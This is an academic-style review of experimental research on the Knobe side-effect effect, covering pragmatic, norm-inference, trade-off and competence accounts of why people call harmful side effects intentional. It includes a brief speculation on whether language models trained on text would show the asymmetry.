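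Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* (2022), objected that the longer statement bundles several claims together. Lindauer and Southwood's conclusion requires that people who agreed with the whole statement also agreed with its first part, and a statement of the form "not A but B" doesn't guarantee that. Someone might accept the denial of intention in order to express blame, since the statement offered no other way to do so. This objection uses the pragmatic account's own reasoning against the experiment. "Not A but B" can also mean that A is too weak. A person who says "Shaq isn't big, but huge" still thinks that the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal is big. Similarly, a participant may have understood the statement to mean that the chairman did something worse than harm the environment intentionally.

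To test this, their first study had 67 people read the harm story and rank four statements, which covered every combination of harming or not harming intentionally with being or not being knowingly responsible and to blame. On the pragmatic account, "not intentionally, but to blame" should have ranked highest, because it states what people supposedly believe and excuses nobody. Only 20.9% of participants ranked it first, while 52.2% put "intentionally, and to blame" first. About two thirds ranked the statement that affirmed intention above the one that denied it. The difference in average rank was modest (1.90 against 2.34) and fell just short of the usual threshold for significance on the statistical test better suited to rankings.

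In a second study, 250 people rated their agreement with these statements on a seven-point scale. Some saw one statement and others saw all four. Both groups gave "intentionally, and to blame" practically the same ratings. If people endorsed it only to condemn the chairman, those who saw all four should have been less willing to endorse it, because they had other ways to condemn him.

The third study, which did not use "but", is the simplest and the most damaging to the pragmatic account. After reading the harm story, 54 people first rated a statement that the chairman knowingly harmed the environment, is morally responsible and deserves blame. They then rated a separate statement that he harmed it intentionally. Having already condemned him, they were free to disagree with it. On average they clearly agreed, slightly more strongly than they had with the statement about blame. No one accepted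 that he was to blame but denied that he had acted intentionally, although the pragmatic account attributes this combination to most people.

It is odd that nobody blamed the chairman while saying that the harm was not intentional, since close to a fifth of Knobe's original readers said it was not intentional, and presumably some of them blamed him. The sample with no such people was small and recruited through an online advertisement for a free personality test. A defender of the pragmatic account might also say that a flat denial of intention sounds like taking back some of the blame, even straight after expressing it. That reply doesn't work for the ranking study, where one statement included both the blame and the denial of intention, and people still preferred the other. The account may be right about some people, but it can't be the main reason why most people call the harm intentional.

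### One word, two questions

Sytsma and colleagues also found that half of the 50 people who rated all four statements on a single page agreed with two that appear to contradict each other, which neither side had predicted. Of the 50, 80% agreed with "intentionally, and to blame" and 60% agreed with "not intentionally, but to blame". Only 30% accepted the first without the second, and 10% accepted the second without the first.

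This also counts against one of the explanations for Lindauer and Southwood's result. If people accepted the denial only because they had no other way to blame the chairman, they should have stopped when a better statement was available, and they didn't. The authors disagree among themselves about what does explain the result. One possibility is that when "but" contrasts "intentionally" with "knowingly", people take "intentionally" in a narrow sense that requires wanting the harm or choosing it as a means. Without the contrast, they may take it in a wide sense that requires only knowing about the harm and being to blame for it. Both statements would then be true, although it is surprising that people would switch between senses so easily.

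There is independent evidence for two senses. Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020), in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, ran four experiments on how people interpret the harm and help questions. When the side effect is helpful, people interpret the question either literally, as being about whether helping was the agent's intentional action, or as being about why he acted. When the side effect is harmful, they interpret it as being about whether he intentionally *acted*, knowing that harm would follow. These differences in interpretation helped explain the differences in people's answers.

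On this reading, both of the usual answers are correct. In one case the chairman was not trying to help the environment, and in the other he deliberately started a program that he knew would harm it. Both statements are true even under the 1997 model. Researchers who assumed that the two groups had answered the same question would be the ones mistaken. Unlike in Adams and Steadman's proposal, people say exactly what they believe. The evidence is not decisive, though, because people who explain what a question meant may be partly justifying their answer.

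Nichols and Ulatowski found a similar division when they asked people to explain their answers. Those who said the chairman had acted intentionally tended to mention what he knew, while those who disagreed tended to mention his motives. Cova concludes that "intentionally" has more than one meaning and that context determines which one people use.

But these findings leave open why people ask different questions about the two stories. The stories differ only in whether the program harms or helps, so something about harm must lead people to ask what the chairman knew, while something about help leads them to ask what he wanted. Laurent and colleagues doubt that the asymmetry reveals much about people's core understanding of intentional action. That is reasonable if people choose the question before they apply the concept. But if knowing which question to ask is part of knowing how to use "intentionally",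 then the word's meaning does involve morality, and their disagreement with Knobe is much smaller.

### The company that "intentionally" keeps

Surveys may be a poor way to find out what people want to convey, because each new question raises its own problems of interpretation. *The Side-Effect Effect and "Intentionally"*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports how people use the word when they aren't answering a researcher's questions. It draws on the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts in which "intentionally" occurs 7,511 times, or about seven times per million words.

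The researchers listed the verbs and adjectives that directly follow "intentionally" and examined a random sample of 100 lines. Most uses concern violence, deception, theft, oppression or emotional harm, and the most common adjective after the word is "misleading". Neutral uses often describe a design choice, as in "This page is intentionally left blank". Fewer than 10% of uses are positive.

They argue that one would not expect this if people used "intentionally" only to say whether an action was intentional. People sometimes help by accident, so "helped" should need clarifying too. In the corpus, "intentionally" also appears before verbs such as "murder" and "sabotage", which already imply intent. In the abstract, they call these results preliminary and offer two hypotheses about why people accept "intentionally harmed" and reject "intentionally helped".

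One hypothesis is priming. Words pick up associations from the words they often appear with. "Cause", for example, has negative associations because people mostly speak of causing accidents, damage and concern. If readers have mainly seen "intentionally" used with words for bad things, "intentionally harmed" will sound right to them and "intentionally helped" will sound off, whatever they think about the chairman's state of mind. The other hypothesis is that the word's meaning has changed. "Intentionally" may be turning into an intensifier, as "pretty" did in "pretty ugly". Or listeners may have inferred blame from it so often that blame has become part of its meaning.

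Whether people's answers show competence or error depends largely on which hypothesis is true. If people agree with a phrase because it sounds familiar, they are making a performance error. If the word's meaning has changed, so that what began as an implicature is now part of the literal meaning, they are using the word correctly in current English. In that case, Adams and Steadman would be right about where the asymmetry came from but wrong to think that people don't mean what they say.

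The corpus figures don't yet establish either hypothesis. People mostly specify whether an act was intentional when somebody might doubt it and the answer matters, which is usually when something has gone wrong. A word that meant only "on purpose" could therefore appear mainly in bad contexts. The imbalance needn't reflect what people do on purpose. *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios* starts from the commonsense assumption that most everyday intentional actions aim at good outcomes. Redundancy is weak evidence too, since people use redundant phrases such as "free gift". Both hypotheses also concern an English adverb, but the asymmetry appears among Hindi speakers and in Knobe's "in order to" sentences, which don't contain the adverb.

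Even so, the pattern could matter for a system that learns what words mean from text. The researchers didn't test a language model, so this is an inference from how pretraining works. If writers mostly put "intentionally" next to words for harm, a model trained on their text may assign a higher probability to "intentionally harmed" than to "intentionally helped". This could bias its answers about the chairman even if nothing in the model tracks what he wanted. People also learn about intentional action by acting and by watching others act, but a model trained only on text lacks that experience to correct for lopsided usage.

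The tilt might be slight, because a model's answer depends on the whole story as well as on how common a phrase is. If patterns of word use do produce the asymmetry, a pretrained model should show it before any finetuning, and the rating gap should shrink when the question avoids the word "intentionally".

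## The view that breaking a norm reveals the agent's attitude

If most people believe their answer about the chairman, and anger doesn't produce it, they may be drawing a sensible conclusion about him. The chairmen in the harm and help stories say much the same thing, but only the one in the harm story goes ahead with something most people would hesitate to do, and this could reveal more about him than his words do. The stories would then contain different evidence about the chairman's mind, and it would be reasonable to answer them differently.

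### Why a breach is informative

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010) developed and tested this view in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*. They begin with the example of academic dress. A graduation ceremony requires speakers to wear a black gown, so nobody concludes that a speaker who wears one loves black gowns. Someone who wears the same gown in a café must have some other reason. Perhaps he wants to look scholarly, or has mistaken the date of the ceremony.

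On this account, people start with a guess about an agent's desires and character, based on the situation and the norms that apply, and revise it when they see what he does. Knowingly breaking a norm changes the guess a lot, because the agent must have had a motive strong enough to outweigh his reason to comply. Compliance hardly changes it, because that reason already explains what he did. Whether people call a side effect intentional depends on the revised guess. Morality therefore affects the judgment only as evidence about the agent's mind, and the 1997 model of the concept of intentional action does not need to change.

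An illustration with made-up numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose that 20% of chairmen disregard the environment. They start a profitable program 90% of the time whether it harms the environment or helps it, because the difference doesn't matter to them. An ordinary chairman starts it 20% of the time if it harms the environment and 95% of the time if it helps. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a chairman who went ahead is one of those who disregard the environment:

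P(disregards | goes ahead) = P(goes ahead | disregards) × P(disregards) ÷ P(goes ahead)

- Harm: (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.53
- Help: (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.19

Approving the harmful program raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.53, while approving the helpful one leaves it almost unchanged. Someone who drew the same conclusion about both chairmen would be ignoring evidence.

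The calculation gives the probability that the chairman disregards the environment, not the probability that he harmed it intentionally. On the 1997 model, he still lacks a desire for the harm and an intention to bring it about. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that breaking the norm shows how the harmful chairman ranks his values. He must value profit above the part of the environment he damages, whereas the helpful chairman never has to choose between them. Ranking the environment so low may be enough to meet the model's requirements for desire and intention, even if he doesn't actively want the damage. Or people may call an act intentional when the agent rejected an obvious alternative. Uttich and Lombrozo leave both possibilities open, and their experiments don't test either directly.

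### Changing the norm and keeping the harm

In the chairman cases, the side effect that breaks a norm is also the bad one, so a theory about norms and a theory about badness predict the same answers. Uttich and Lombrozo's first experiment separated the two by giving 300 Berkeley students stories in which an industry standard determined whether the agent was breaking a norm. In one, a chairman starts a program with a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. A regulator that can't enforce its standards has said that companies should start such programs only if the chance of harm is under 5% in one version of the story, or under 45% in the other. The risk, the damage and the chairman's indifference are the same in both versions, but he breaches only the 5% standard.

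Other stories used a convention with no moral content. In these, a company's gizmos will come out black, and the industry's custom is to make them darker than blue in one version and lighter than blue in another. The students rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it would be to say that the agent brought about the side effect intentionally. Across all the stories, they gave higher ratings when the agent broke the norm. The experiment detected no difference in this effect between moral standards and conventions.

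The result was weaker for the story about pollution. Taken alone, that story produced ratings of 5.2 for breaking the norm and 4.8 for following it, a difference that chance could easily explain with 50 readers. Uttich and Lombrozo repeated the story with 431 people and found a reliable difference of about half a point, 4.96 against 4.42. The difference for the original chairman cases in *Many Labs 2* was more than three points, though the question there was worded differently.

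Uttich and Lombrozo acknowledge that their differences are modest, and that readers often rated the side effect above the midpoint even when the agent complied with the industry standard. They explain this by saying that everyone who read about pollution also applied the general norm against harming the environment, so the standard could only add to that norm's influence. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether the general norm or the badness of pollution itself explains the rest of the usual gap. Readers may also have used the stated standard to judge how bad the risk was. A 25% chance of damage sounds worse to someone who has just read that the acceptable limit is 5%.

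Their second experiment addressed this last problem by using side effects that people already consider good or bad and varying the norms of the agent's community. Each of 96 students imagined assisting a superhero or a supervillain who was deciding whom to promote. In one story, a henchman, Bob, robs a bank by releasing a toxin that will also make the townspeople more (or less) vulnerable to a poison in their water. Bob says he doesn't care about their health. In the superhero version, the agent releases the toxin to stop a robbery. Supervillains do evil whenever they can, so in their community the helpful side effect breaks the norm.

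The students showed the usual asymmetry for heroes but not for villains. On average they rated the villains' helpful side effects as somewhat more intentional than the harmful ones, which Uttich and Lombrozo describe as a reversal. There were only eight students for each version of each story, so it is safer to say only that the usual asymmetry did not hold for villains. When asked for their personal opinion, the students still called the helpful side effects good and the harmful ones bad, so their own morals hadn't changed.

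This result is harder to interpret because the instructions told students to answer the question about intention as if the supervillain had asked it. Some may have said that Bob helped the town intentionally because a villain's assistant would say so, without believing it themselves.

In *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*, Cova got a different result when he asked people to answer for themselves. He was testing the philosopher Frank Hindriks's theory that an indifferent agent brings about a side effect intentionally if he believes the effect is a reason not to act but acts anyway. Cova wrote two stories about a man named Joe, whose racist family taught him that it is a duty to rid the world of non-white people. Joe himself feels nothing about them. In both stories, he diverts a runaway trolley to save five white workmen and says he doesn't care that this will also affect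 a Black workman, who is killed in one version and saved in the other.

By Joe's own standards, the rescue breaks the norm. But among the 83 people who recognized the outcome as a side effect, the average intentionality rating was 4.30 out of 7 for the death and 3.07 for the rescue, so they seem to have relied on their own norms. Uttich and Lombrozo had already considered a similar case, in which a terrorist welcomes the prospect of hurting some Australians as a side effect. They suggested that readers still hold him to a universal norm against harming people for no reason, and readers could be holding Joe to it too. But breaking a norm reveals a strong motive only if the agent saw a reason not to break it. If Joe sees no reason to spare the man, killing him takes no special motive, and readers who know this can infer little from the killing.

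### Predicting what the agent will do next

If people attribute attitudes to predict behavior, breaking a norm should change predictions more than following one does. In Uttich and Lombrozo's third experiment, 156 students predicted what a chairman and a doctor would do the following month. One group knew nothing about either man's past. The others had read the harm or the help version of the chairman story and a matching story about a doctor who treats a patient's blood pressure, knowing the treatment will also hurt or help the patient's stomach. The students predicted whether the agent's next decision would have a similar good or bad effect, and whether he would exceed ethical standards or violate them.

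Students who had read about harm made the most pessimistic predictions, which fits the account. But students who had read about help were also more pessimistic than the uninformed group. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that failing to welcome a benefit to the environment is itself a breach of a norm. If so, readers could infer something unflattering about the helpful chairman from his remark.

The results for the doctor fit this view less well. In a separate check, 72 people rated the harm to the patient's stomach as much more intentional than the help (4.5 against 2.3). Yet predictions about the doctor's next side effect did not differ reliably between the harm and help versions, and the difference in predictions about his ethics was only borderline. Uttich and Lombrozo also concede that rival theories could account for the prediction results, since moral judgment might influence every attitude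 people attribute to someone, and therefore what they predict.

### Knowing that one is breaking a norm

The philosopher Richard Holton (2010), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, reaches a similar verdict without supposing that readers discover a hidden attitude. He starts from an asymmetry between violating a norm and conforming to one. A person who knowingly violates a norm violates it intentionally. To conform to a norm intentionally, he has to be guided by it, which means he would have acted differently if it had required something else.

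A driver who knows the speed limit is 50 and drives at 70 is breaking it intentionally, even if she only wants to get home. A driver whose old van can't go faster than 45 is not keeping to the limit intentionally, even if he knows what it is. He would be if he were ready to slow down for a lower limit. The harmful chairman is like the speeding driver because he knows he is breaking a norm, while the helpful chairman is like the van driver because he would have started the program whatever the norm required.

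This explanation works even if both chairmen are as indifferent as they claim. It still needs a step from "he intentionally broke the norm against harming the environment" to "he intentionally harmed the environment", because people can do something intentionally under one description and not under another. Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta but did not intentionally marry his mother, because he didn't know that she was his mother. The chairman knows both that he is harming the environment and that this breaks a norm, so the step is easier to accept in his case.

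Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, ran two large experiments that repeated and extended twelve earlier studies of how norm violations affect judgments about intention, causation and other matters. They kept the agent's action the same and varied whether he knew he was breaking a norm. The violation's effect on people's judgments depended largely on whether he knew. Holton's view and Uttich and Lombrozo's both predict this, because an accidental breach doesn't show that anything outweighed the norm. But people also blame an agent less for a breach he didn't know about, so the finding doesn't rule out the view that blame drives the judgment.

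### Costs that an agent knowingly pays

The Knobe effect may not depend on a norm. In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action: Philosophical and Experimental Issues*, Edouard Machery (2008) proposed that people see the damage in the harm story as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and that they regard such costs as intentionally incurred. Helping the environment isn't a cost, so the same reasoning doesn't apply. Machery calls this the trade-off hypothesis and argues that the effect probably has nothing to do with morality.

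To test it, he gave 126 students one of two stories about Joe, a thirsty man who wants the biggest smoothie in the shop. In one, the cashier says that the drink now costs a dollar more than it used to. In the other, it comes in a commemorative cup. Joe replies that he doesn't care about the dollar (or the cup) and just wants the biggest smoothie. Among students who read about the dollar, 95% said that he paid it intentionally, while 45% of those who read about the cup said that he got it intentionally. Large majorities thought that both outcomes deserved neither praise nor blame.

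The dollar is a poor example of a side effect, however. Paying it is Joe's means of getting the drink, and most theories already count a chosen means as intentional. Machery thinks it is simpler to explain both the dollar and the pollution as costs, but he accepts that the objection needs further research.

In a second test, Machery used a trolley that will kill five workmen unless a man named John diverts it. In one version, John knows that diverting it will kill a single workman on the other track, and 56% of readers said he caused this death intentionally. In the other, a dog is on the main track with the five men, and 23% said John saved it intentionally. Among other readers, 81% said it was appropriate to cause the death, and 93% said it was appropriate to save the dog. He concluded that Knobe's account should have predicted a "no" in both cases.

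That doesn't follow, because an appropriate decision can have a bad side effect. A reader may approve of saving five people and still think the sixth man's death is terrible, and Knobe's account depends on how people evaluate the side effect. The stories also differ in that John says he doesn't care at all about saving the dog but doesn't say anything similar about the workman.

The trade-off hypothesis also leaves unclear who has to regard the side effect as a cost. Cova describes a terrorist who defuses a bomb to save his son, knowing that this will also save Americans he would rather see dead. Saving them is a cost to him, yet in one sample only 23% said that he saved them intentionally. In the story about the Australians, the terrorist regards the harm as a bonus, but most readers still call it intentional. Both cases count against the hypothesis if the agent has to see the side effect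 as a cost. If only the reader has to, the hypothesis depends on the reader's values again and becomes more like the explanations that Machery rejected.

Uttich and Lombrozo treat costs as another kind of evidence. Someone who accepts a cost, like someone who breaks a norm, must have a reason that outweighs it. They use this to explain why people call the lost sales in New Jersey intentional without blaming anyone. The head of a company always has a reason to raise sales everywhere, so accepting a loss in one place shows that something else mattered more.

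Knobe objects that explanations designed only for the word "intentionally" leave a wider pattern unexplained. When a side effect is bad, people are also more willing to say that the agent *decided* on it, *was in favor of* it or even *advocated* it. The norm-inference account can handle these cases better than the trade-off hypothesis, because an inferred attitude could affect all of these judgments. It has more difficulty with causation, since norms also influence what people identify as the cause of an event, and whether one thing caused another isn't a fact about anyone's attitude.

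### Flowers on an imaginary planet

Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019), in *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, tested several of these theories with four stories, each involving a different norm. In all of them, Snoj, who lives on another planet, wants his tree to grow as tall as possible. A shopkeeper warns him that a fertilizer will affect the flowers near the tree, but Snoj says he doesn't care and buys it. In the moral story, the fertilizer makes a neighbor's beloved flowers multiply or die. In the other three, it produces yellow or blue flowers on a planet where a rule allows only yellow ones, where everybody plants only yellow ones, or where all flowers are yellow.

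In the first experiment, 320 people rated how intentional the side effect was. In the next experiments, new groups rated the features that matter in each theory: whether Snoj ought to buy the fertilizer, whether his action was surprising, whether he was to blame, and what attitude the inhabitants normally have toward such an outcome. The table gives the difference in average rating, on seven-point scales, between versions where he keeps the norm and versions where he breaks it. A positive number is in the direction the theories predict, and an asterisk marks a statistically reliable difference.

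| Norm | Intentional | Ought to buy | Surprising | Blame | Normal attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 1.43* | 2.47* | 0.82 | 2.40* | 2.23* |
| Rule about color | 1.00* | 2.00* | 1.03* | 1.47* | 1.40* |
| Everyone plants yellow | 1.10* | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.70* |
| All flowers are yellow | −0.30 | 0.73 | 1.20* | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The custom of planting yellow flowers is hard for Holton and for theories based on blame to explain. Readers rated producing blue flowers as more intentional than producing yellow ones, though they saw little difference in what Snoj ought to buy or in how much he was to blame. When Proft and colleagues asked instead what the other inhabitants would say he ought to do, readers expected the inhabitants to prefer the norm-keeping fertilizer in all four stories, which doesn't match the intentionality ratings either.

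Uttich and Lombrozo suspected that breaking a merely statistical norm would also be informative, as when someone adds cream and sugar where most people drink their coffee black. A story about the planet Zeik, where all flowers are yellow, is a problem for this view. Blue flowers there surprised readers more than yellow ones did, but readers did not consider them more intentional. Only the inhabitants' normal attitude followed the same pattern as the intentionality ratings, which favors Dean Pettit and Knobe's theory that people compare an agent's attitude with the usual one.

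Proft and colleagues acknowledge that surprise is only one sign that an action is informative, but the norm-inference account has a better reply, based on its central claim that norms give people reasons. The fact that flowers are yellow gives nobody a reason to keep them yellow, so Snoj has no reason to outweigh, and the account should predict no asymmetry. A custom that everyone follows might well give him a reason, even if readers hesitate to say that he ought to comply. On this reply, the results count against the account's extension to statistical patterns but not against the original account.

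A final experiment with 80 people reused the story of the planet where all flowers are yellow and added a sentence about how most inhabitants would feel about blue ones. The average intentionality rating for the blue flowers was 4.35 when the inhabitants would be reluctant and 3.18 when they would be excited. This shows that other people's attitudes influence the judgment, but it doesn't settle which theory is right, because their reluctance is also a reason not to grow blue flowers. The contrast between the four norms is also uncertain, because the test of whether the asymmetry differed among them fell just short of statistical significance and every story had the same plot.

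### What is left to infer?

The chairman announces that he doesn't care at all about harming (or helping) the environment. Readers who believe him already know his attitude, which is the same in both stories, so they don't need to infer it from what he does.

Extending the earlier illustration shows how serious this objection is. Suppose that 90% of chairmen who disregard the environment would make such a remark, compared with 5% of ordinary ones, and that within each group the remark is unrelated to what they decide. The remark alone raises the probability that the chairman disregards the environment from 0.2 to about 0.82. His decision then brings it to 0.95 in the harm story and 0.81 in the help story. The difference between the stories is now 0.14, down from 0.34 without the remark. A more convincing remark would reduce it further, yet the Knobe effect is very large in these stories.

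Perhaps readers don't believe the chairman. Cova repeated the chairman cases and asked people whether the chairman *wanted* to bring about the side effect. The average answer on a seven-point scale was 3.78 for harm and 1.37 for help, so people saw more desire in the harmful chairman. But 3.78 is just below the midpoint, so on average they didn't agree that he wanted the harm.

Inferred desire also can't explain the whole asymmetry. Cova describes a test by Guglielmo and Malle that changed the help story so that the chairman is delighted to help. Readers thought that he wanted to help about as much as the original chairman wanted to harm (3.67 and 3.55), but 56% said that he helped intentionally, while 87% said that the original chairman harmed intentionally. The 56% is far higher than in the usual help story, so desire clearly matters, but matching the two chairmen's desires still left a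 gap of 31 percentage points.

Uttich and Lombrozo's explanation of another case makes it harder for them to say that readers doubt the chairman's stated attitude. They discuss a city planner who reduces pollution knowing that this will increase unemployment, and says he feels awful about it. People rate the unemployment as bad but don't call it intentional. Uttich and Lombrozo explain that readers already know the planner's attitude and have no reason to doubt it, so they don't need to infer one. But the chairman has also stated his attitude, and his statement should be easier to believe, since people are more likely to fake regret than callousness.

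A better defense relies on the ranking. Many people who say they don't care about the environment would hesitate if they were about to damage it. The harmful chairman has shown that he means it, while the helpful chairman's claim remains untested. This is a legitimate reason to draw different conclusions about the two men, and the remaining difference of 0.14 reflects it. But it is hard to see how this could explain a gap as large as 82% versus 23%, unless readers give the chairman's words very little weight.

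Holton's view avoids the problem because the chairman's knowledge is enough, so readers have nothing to discover. Uttich and Lombrozo could also argue that the same attitude bears differently on each story, so that certainty about both chairmen's disregard for the environment makes it more natural to say that one harmed it intentionally, but not that the other helped it intentionally. That would preserve the asymmetry, but the asymmetry would come from a rule rather than an inference. Disregard would be enough for intentional harm but not for intentional help, and such a rule is part of the concept itself.

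If there is no such rule, and readers are inferring an attitude that the chairman has already stated, their answers to the chairman cases are at least partly a performance error. They would be applying a habit that works well with real executives, who seldom announce that they don't care, to a case where it isn't needed. A developer could test this by giving raters stories with progressively more detail about what the agent wants and would be willing to do. If the asymmetry comes from filling in missing information, the rating gap should shrink as the detail increases.

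## The view that this is how the concept works

On this view, people bring about a bad effect intentionally if they know about it and don't care, but a good effect requires more. If this is right, most people answer both chairman cases correctly. Knobe has defended this kind of view for two decades, though his reasons changed between 2006 and 2010. A later rival view implies the same answers without making morality part of the concept.

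### A concept for assigning praise and blame

Knobe's 2006 argument starts from the premise that people use judgments about intention largely to decide who deserves praise or blame. As Cova explains the argument in his review, someone who learns that an action had a bad result needs facts about the agent's mind to decide whether he is to blame. If the agent knew the result would follow, that is usually enough for blame but not for praise. A concept suited to assigning praise and blame would therefore count a bad result as intentional if the agent tried to bring it about or foresaw it, but a good result only if he tried to bring it about.

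This rule matches the answers most people give about both chairmen. It also reverses Nadelhoffer's order, in which blame comes first. On Knobe's view, people see that the damage is bad, judge that it was intentional, and blame the chairman partly because of that judgment.

The rule fails when the agent regrets the harm. Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman wrote a story about a woman who fills in a pond, knowing and regretting that this will make some children sad. Hindriks reports in *Normativity in Action* that people's average rating for whether she did this intentionally was 3.19 out of 7, compared with 5.79 for the harmful chairman. When Guglielmo and Malle had the chairman regard the damage as unfortunate, the share of people who called the damage intentional fell from 87% to 40%. He foresaw the same damage in both versions, so a rule based on foresight and badness can't explain the drop.

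### The same pattern in other judgments

In his 2010 review, Knobe conceded that an effect limited to "intentionally" would be weak evidence about competence. Established theories of deciding, wanting and causing give morality no role, and it would be odd if the concept of intentional action worked differently from these related concepts. He answered that the related concepts show the asymmetry too. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Hindriks reports the ratings for desire, and the rest come from Knobe's review.

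| Statement | Good or permitted | Bad or forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| The chairman decided to help/harm the environment | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| The agent was in favor of the side effect | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The chairman desired to help/harm the environment | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| He increased profits *by* helping/harming the environment | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| The assistant/professor caused the problem | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| The doctor ended the man's life (rather than allowing it to end) | 3.0 | 4.6 |

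The causation ratings come from a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors aren't, but both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Both contributed equally to the shortage, yet most readers say that only the professor caused it.

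In the last story, a doctor disconnects a dying, unconscious homeless man from a respirator. In one version he does it so that the man can die with dignity, and in the other because he thinks a "bum" is wasting his time. He hopes for the man's death in both versions, but readers tend to say that the first doctor allowed the man's life to end and that the second ended it.

Judgments about knowledge follow the same pattern. Hindriks cites research by James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter in which people were more willing to say that the chairman knew his program would harm the environment than that he knew it would help.

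Knobe's case for competence also depends on the failure of other explanations. If something interferes with a concept that has no moral content, the asymmetry should disappear when researchers remove the interference, and he argued that nobody had managed this. Blame was the obvious candidate, but in experiments where breaking a rule has a good result, people still see the rule-breaker as more of a cause, although there is no bad outcome to blame him for. An example would be a version of the pen case in which the receptionist had been planning to stab the head of the department in the eye, so that the lack of pens was good. In unpublished work, Keys and Pizarro found that describing the chairman as nice or nasty changed how much people blamed him but had no significant effect on whether they thought he had acted intentionally.

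Later evidence weakens part of this argument. The 2025 study found a much smaller asymmetry in patients with prefrontal damage than in healthy adults, so the asymmetry can shrink, although the damage could have either removed something that interferes with the competence or impaired part of the competence itself. The breadth of the pattern is also ambiguous, because a widespread competence and a widespread error would both affect many concepts. Whether the chairman knew about an effect has no obvious connection to whether the effect was good, and Hindriks thinks that at least the asymmetry in judgments about knowledge is probably a bias. If moral judgment can bias what people say about knowledge, it may also bias what they say about intention and desire.

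### Comparing the agent's attitude with the expected one

Under the mechanism that Pettit and Knobe proposed in 2009, an agent's regret can affect whether people call a side effect intentional. They compare "intentionally" to words like "cold". People call coffee at 20°C cold, but not beer at the same temperature, because they judge each drink against the temperature it is supposed to have. Similarly, people judge an agent's attitude toward an effect against the attitude they expect someone to have.

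Suppose attitudes run from −5 (strongly opposed) to +5 (strongly in favor). People expect a decent chairman to be somewhat opposed to harming the environment, say −3, and somewhat in favor of helping it, say +3. The actual chairman is indifferent in both stories, which puts him at 0.

| | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | | | expected | | | chairman | | | | | |
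| Help | | | | | | chairman | | | expected | | |

An effect counts as intentional if the agent's attitude is far enough above the expected one. Indifference is three points above the expected attitude to harm and three points below the expected attitude to help, so only the harm counts as intentional. The woman who regrets filling in the pond is at about −3, which is the attitude people expect of her, so she doesn't make the children sad intentionally, although she knows that filling it in will make them sad.

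Different words can require different distances. If "intentionally" requires two points and "in favor of" requires three, the harmful chairman clearly harms the environment intentionally but is only on the borderline of being in favor of harming it. That would explain why people's ratings for "in favor of" are close to the middle of the scale. However, an account that can choose a new distance for each word can fit almost any rating of the harm. It would still count against the account if people applied one of these words more readily to the helpful chairman than to the harmful one.

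Knobe explains the expected attitude by how people think about alternatives. Someone who sees a dented car compares it with an undented one, rather than with a car floating in the air. Someone who reads about the helpful chairman likewise thinks of a chairman who would have been glad to help, and it hardly occurs to them that he might have tried to avoid helping. Moral judgment influences which alternatives seem worth considering. People can make this judgment before they know anything about the chairman, so it doesn't depend on blaming him.

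Cova checked the two expected attitudes with the original stories. Among the 91 people who recognized the outcome as a side effect, average agreement that the chairman *should* have been reluctant was 5.30 out of 7 for harm and 1.69 for help. Average agreement that he should have wanted the outcome was 1.90 for harm and 4.98 for help. These averages support the positions on the scale. People who expected more desire also gave lower intentionality ratings, with a correlation of −0.80, but this adds little because the figure combines readers of both stories, and any two judgments that differ sharply between harm and help would then be strongly correlated.

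One of Knobe's own cases causes more trouble. The head of a company in Nazi Germany makes a change to increase profits, knowing that it will violate a law for identifying people to send to concentration camps, and says he doesn't care about that. In another version, the change fulfills the law. Modern readers presumably think he should want to violate the law, so his indifference falls short of the attitude they expect, and they should not call the violation intentional. But 81% said that he violated the law intentionally, and 30% said that he fulfilled it intentionally.

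Cova would keep the mechanism but let any kind of expectation set the standard, including a law, a habit or what someone in the agent's position would normally want. When expectations conflict, the most salient one sets the standard. This accounts for both the Nazi law and the lost sales in New Jersey. The weakness of relying on salience is that researchers can always name an expectation that fits readers' answers afterward, unless they can measure which one readers have in mind before seeing those answers.

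### Reasons that the agent ignores

Hindriks agrees that the usual answers are competent but thinks Knobe is wrong about where the standard comes from. He argues that acting intentionally is acting with a certain frame of mind, so whether the chairman acted intentionally can't depend on the moral views of whoever is reading about him. On Pettit and Knobe's account it can, and the chairman needn't be aware of the standard.

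His alternative uses normative reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action whether or not they move the agent. The harmful chairman knows of a reason against his program and ignores it, which is enough for intentional harm. The helpful chairman ignores a reason *for* his program, which isn't enough for intentional help, just as it isn't enough for praise. The woman at the pond gives the children's sadness some weight, so she doesn't ignore it. Under the Nazi law, the head of the company has, from his own standpoint, a reason to obey, and he disregards that reason.

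This explains regret and the Nazi law well, but it requires the chairman to believe that the damage counts against the program, and readers don't seem to think he believes that. In Cova's experiment, readers' average agreement that the chairman thought harming the environment was a reason not to start the program was only 1.65 out of 7, slightly lower than the 1.88 for helping. Hindriks could answer that readers took the question to be about whether the chairman gave the damage any weight, which he obviously didn't. But readers also disagreed that he thought he *should not* harm the environment (1.98) or that he thought harming it was bad (2.33). These results, along with the story in which racist Joe's own standards failed to predict people's answers, are strong evidence that people don't judge the chairman by his own beliefs about what he ought to do.

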